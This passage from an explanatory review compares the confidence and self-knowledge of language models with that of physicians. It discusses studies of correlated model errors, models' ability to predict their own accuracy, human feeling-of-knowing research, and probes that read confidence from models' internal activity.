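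Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a group of them gives fewer independent answers than its size suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

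*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 yes-or-no events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula above, with a correlation of 0.78, averaging 20 such models would reduce error no more than averaging 1.3 independent ones. But the correlation doesn't show that the models work alike, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two ignorant forecasters whose guesses scattered independently around 50%, by about 20 points, would have errors correlated at about 0.86 on events that happen half the time. The wrong options that models share are better evidence that they work alike.

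Physicians share misconceptions with one another, as models do, but they don't seem to share all of the models' misconceptions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that an individual physician named the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases in which a model left it off its list.

### Do models know their own strengths?

If models make similar errors, their confidence may also be similar. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model. They used 20 models, from the old Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions each. The sets covered general knowledge, academic subjects, contract law, scientific programming and two levels of competition mathematics.

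Before attempting a question, each model said yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without some extra material, such as a Wikipedia passage or the answer options. (In a second version, the model had already succeeded with the material and said whether it would have managed without it. The overall pattern was much the same.)

Two models can agree about which questions are hard and still give different answers, if one answers yes to nearly everything and the other only to easier questions. Moran and Whiting therefore assumed that each model has an unobserved difficulty rating for each question and answers yes when that rating falls below the model's own cutoff. They then estimated how closely the models' ratings agreed. One common scale accounted for 55% of the variation on general knowledge and 48% on academic subjects, so the models seemed to rate difficulty similarly and differ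 mainly in their cutoffs. The pattern was less clear for contract law, where the first scale accounted for 36% and a second for 31%. The method's assumptions failed on mathematics and programming.

The more direct test compared models in pairs. If yes-or-no answers reflect each model's own strengths, then of two equally accurate models, the one that answers yes should do better on questions where the other answers no. The average relation was 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for the easier mathematics set, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. Even these values came partly from pairs with very different accuracy. A strong model that always answers yes and a weak one that always answers no will produce a positive value, even though their answers don't depend on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every set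 except the easier mathematics.

That exception came from pairs of one reasoning model and one model without reasoning training, where the typical value was 0.13. Pairs of two models of the same kind showed nothing beyond chance. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it went.

Moran and Whiting also asked one model per set (two for general knowledge) the confidence question 20 times. They compared how well that model's share of yeses and the average of all the models' single answers predicted whether that model would be right.

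| Questions | Model | AUROC2, its own confidence | AUROC2, all models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Contract law | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, easier | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, harder | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

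The group predicted the model's accuracy at least as well as the model did, except on academic subjects, where the two were nearly tied. This is weaker evidence of poor metacognition than it appears, because averaging different judges removes more noise than asking one judge repeatedly. A committee of 20 physicians might also predict a colleague's accuracy better than the colleague could.

A single yes or no is a crude measure of confidence. The models also judged themselves before answering, whereas physicians usually do so afterwards. The results are good evidence against one kind of self-knowledge in these models, but they leave confidence in a finished answer largely untested.

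### How strict should the definition be?

Moran and Whiting's strict definition of self-knowledge covers only what a model can predict about its own ability on a particular question without trying it, and excludes anything the models all share.

A shared sense of difficulty can still be useful. A hospital deciding whether to give a case to any model needs to know only how hard the case is for models in general. Individual self-knowledge matters when the hospital must choose between two models.

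The models' shared sense of confidence is more useful the better it tracks accuracy, and how well it did so varied widely. On general knowledge, the shared confidence scale correlated 0.59 with a similar scale of the models' actual performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions that some models got right and others got wrong. That drop exaggerates the problem, because leaving out the easiest and hardest questions would lower almost any correlation. On contract law, however, the correlation was only 0.04 even with those questions included.

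Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used what models have in common to predict when each would be right. They trained a small model on the graded answers of eight models, and it did better than predictors trained on a single model's answers. When Llama3-70B used this predictor instead of its own token probabilities to decide which questions to decline, it could answer 30% more questions while keeping errors to 5%.

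The other objection is that people might fail the definition too. Koriat (1993), in *How do we know that we know?*, argued that the feeling of knowing an answer comes from trying to retrieve it. Someone who can't name the capital of Chile feels close to the answer because fragments come to mind, and the feeling is only as accurate as the fragments. In later experiments, Koriat (1995) concluded that people have no privileged access to their memory beyond what they can retrieve. If trying a problem first disqualifies a reasoning model, it should also disqualify much of human metacognition, including physicians' ratings of diagnoses they have already made.

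People's confidence also has a large shared component. According to *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, confidence is a better predictor of whether most other people would give the same answer than of whether the answer is right. Similarly, *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* found that experts making diagnoses were less confident in cases on which other experts disagreed. They did not know what the others had said, and the pattern held whether or not the majority was right.

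### The missing control

To find out whether a person's confidence reflects self-knowledge, a researcher can have others predict that person's accuracy too. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) did this in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*. They gave 168 students general-knowledge questions. The students ranked the questions they couldn't answer by how likely they were to recognise the answer, and then took a test on them.

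| Predictor of a student's result | Correlation | Chance of ordering two questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people could recall the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

The students knew something about themselves, since their own feelings predicted their performance better than other people's feelings did. The reverse was mostly true of Moran and Whiting's models. But for the students, how hard others had found each question was a better predictor than their own feelings, mainly on multiple-choice tests.

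*The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993) compared people's predictions of their own test results with predictions made by others. The 106 people tested predicted their own results best, followed by observers who had watched them try to answer, and then by judges who knew almost nothing about them. Observers can therefore see some, but not all, of what people use to judge themselves.

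The vignette experiments by Friedman, Meyer, Lakhlifi and their colleagues had no outside predictors, and most calibration tests of models have none either. The same three comparisons would suit both:

| Outside prediction | If the subject's own confidence is better |
|---|---|
| The share of others who get the case right | The subject knows more than how hard the case is |
| A peer's guess after reading the case | The subject knows more than how hard the case looks |
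| A peer's guess after reading the case and the subject's answer | The subject knows something its answer doesn't reveal |

The first comparison may need no new data for physicians. All 52 physicians in the headache experiment judged the same vignettes, so an analyst could test whether each physician's confidence predicts their own errors better than the other 51 physicians' results do. It may well not predict them better, because average confidence hardly changed between easy and hard vignettes.

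A physician's confidence can predict their accuracy less well than other physicians' results do and still contain some self-knowledge. A fairer check uses only cases of equal difficulty, such as those that about half of all physicians get right. Other physicians' results then predict nothing, so any AUROC2 above 0.50 for a physician's confidence must come from something other than case difficulty. A researcher could also ask physicians how likely a typical colleague is to be right. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* recommends collecting both kinds of estimate and cites evidence that people judge their own level better than their standing among others.

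The peer models used for comparison should be about as skilled as the subject. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own accuracy and each other's on an academic exam. Qwen was better at both, probably because it knew more of the answers (83.5% against 78.3%). When the researchers hid the answers, Qwen's advantage disappeared, and neither model predicted its own accuracy better than the other model did.

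Other experiments give mixed results, perhaps because they test different things. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that a model's reports about its linguistic knowledge described that model no better than one would expect from its similarity to other models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. This suggests that the model knows something about how it decides, which is different from knowing whether it is right.

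### Where confidence comes from

A physician's confidence depends on years of treating patients, reputation, and circumstances. Physicians may overstate their confidence to reassure a patient or understate it to avoid blame. Their confidence may also drop by the end of a long shift for reasons unrelated to the case.

A model has no career to protect and doesn't tire, but its training can favor some levels of confidence over others. After training a model on human writing, developers often train it again on raters' preferences between answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) cites earlier research in which this second stage pushed stated confidence towards the top of the scale. Moran and Whiting suggest that rewarding reasoning models only for right answers has a similar effect.

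The data fit the idea that a model's confidence is partly a habit. Models that answered yes unusually often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Physicians may have such habits too, but these differ from one physician to another, whereas all copies of a model share the same habit.

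A model's answers can also change with details that a physician would barely notice. Lin cites a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. Models may also infer too much from a detail, for example that all prices have risen because one product costs $8 instead of $5. A model's baseline confidence can be hard to establish too. Miao and Ungar report the average confidence of Llama-3.1-8B on one academic exam, with no intervention, as 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another, and don't explain the difference.

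Another difference is memory. A physician remembers last month's missed diagnosis if someone reported it, but a model normally starts each conversation without a record of its earlier answers. Testers can supply one. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B predict the accuracy of other models. When they showed it five similar questions with a model's graded answers, its AUROC2 rose from 0.83 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.73 to 0.80 for another. To compare models fairly with physicians, testers should state whether the model had such a record.

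### What is easier with a model

Most vignette experiments give each physician only a few dozen cases because physicians' time is limited. Moran and Whiting made about 200,000 requests to models for roughly $4,000, or two cents each. If the cases are new to the model, a tester can use thousands of them to measure one model's AUROC2 precisely, which is hardly possible for one physician.

A tester can also repeat a case immediately, without waiting for the model to forget it. The experiment on experts' inconsistency measured the human counterpart of answer consistency by having experts diagnose each case twice, months apart. The less confident they were the first time, the more likely they were to reverse their diagnosis.

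Testers can be less sure of repeating a test exactly with a commercial model. Lin cites large shifts in GPT-4's performance between its March and June 2023 versions and warns that companies may update a model without changing its name. Testers should record the version and date and keep every prompt and raw answer. If developers have released a model's weights, testers can keep a copy that won't change.

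### Reading confidence from inside the model

Testers can also look for confidence that a model doesn't state, for example in the reasoning it writes. Moran and Whiting wrote a simple program that measured features such as length and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". On contract law, Gemini 2.0 Flash's own judgment predicted its accuracy no better than chance (an AUROC2 of 0.47). The program reached 0.66 from the question alone and 0.79 with the reasoning added. It beat the model's own judgment on three of the six sets but, unlike the model, it had been trained on marked answers from the same set. Physicians who think aloud could provide similar text.

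Researchers can measure a model's internal activity as it processes a question, which isn't practical to do with a physician. At each stage of processing, a model represents the text as a list of several thousand numbers. Miao and Ungar had three small open models answer each question 50 times to measure how often each model was right. They then trained a probe, a set of weights on those numbers, to predict this accuracy before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

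Each probe's weights define a direction, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04. The model's activity contained good information about whether it would be right, but its stated confidence seemed to depend on something else.

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the probes for accuracy and stated confidence use different information, because almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, and two different sets of weights can pick up the same information. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. In another check, the closest match between the two kinds of signal had a correlation of 0.40, so they were not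 completely unrelated.

Miao and Ungar also compared the directions for confidence and accuracy in the model's internal activity under two prompts. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the cosine became negative, falling as low as −0.63. They conclude that reasoning contaminates confidence. But their prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activity before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem may have caused the change, but the reasoning itself can't have.

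They then adjusted each model's activity so that its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe. On mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error from 36 points to 11 for Qwen, from 35 to 3 for Mistral and from 15 to 4 for Llama. A tester who only wants a useful confidence estimate could read the probe directly. Both methods require access to the model's internals, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would work on much larger models.

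Miao and Ungar describe the model as knowing when it is likely to be wrong but failing to say so. However, the probe might be detecting only that a question is hard, and the outside-predictor control gives a reason to suspect this. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether each of three small models would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own internal activity or the activity of other models reading the same question. Overall, the other models' activity predicted correctness about as well.

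The models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of the questions, and this agreement could hide any private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activity had a small advantage for factual questions, typically about 0.02 in AUROC2, and none for mathematics. They suggest that retrieving a fact depends on the particular model's memory, while any model can estimate the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text. Diagnosis requires both recall and reasoning, so a probe trained on diagnoses would need the same check before anyone called its output self-knowledge.
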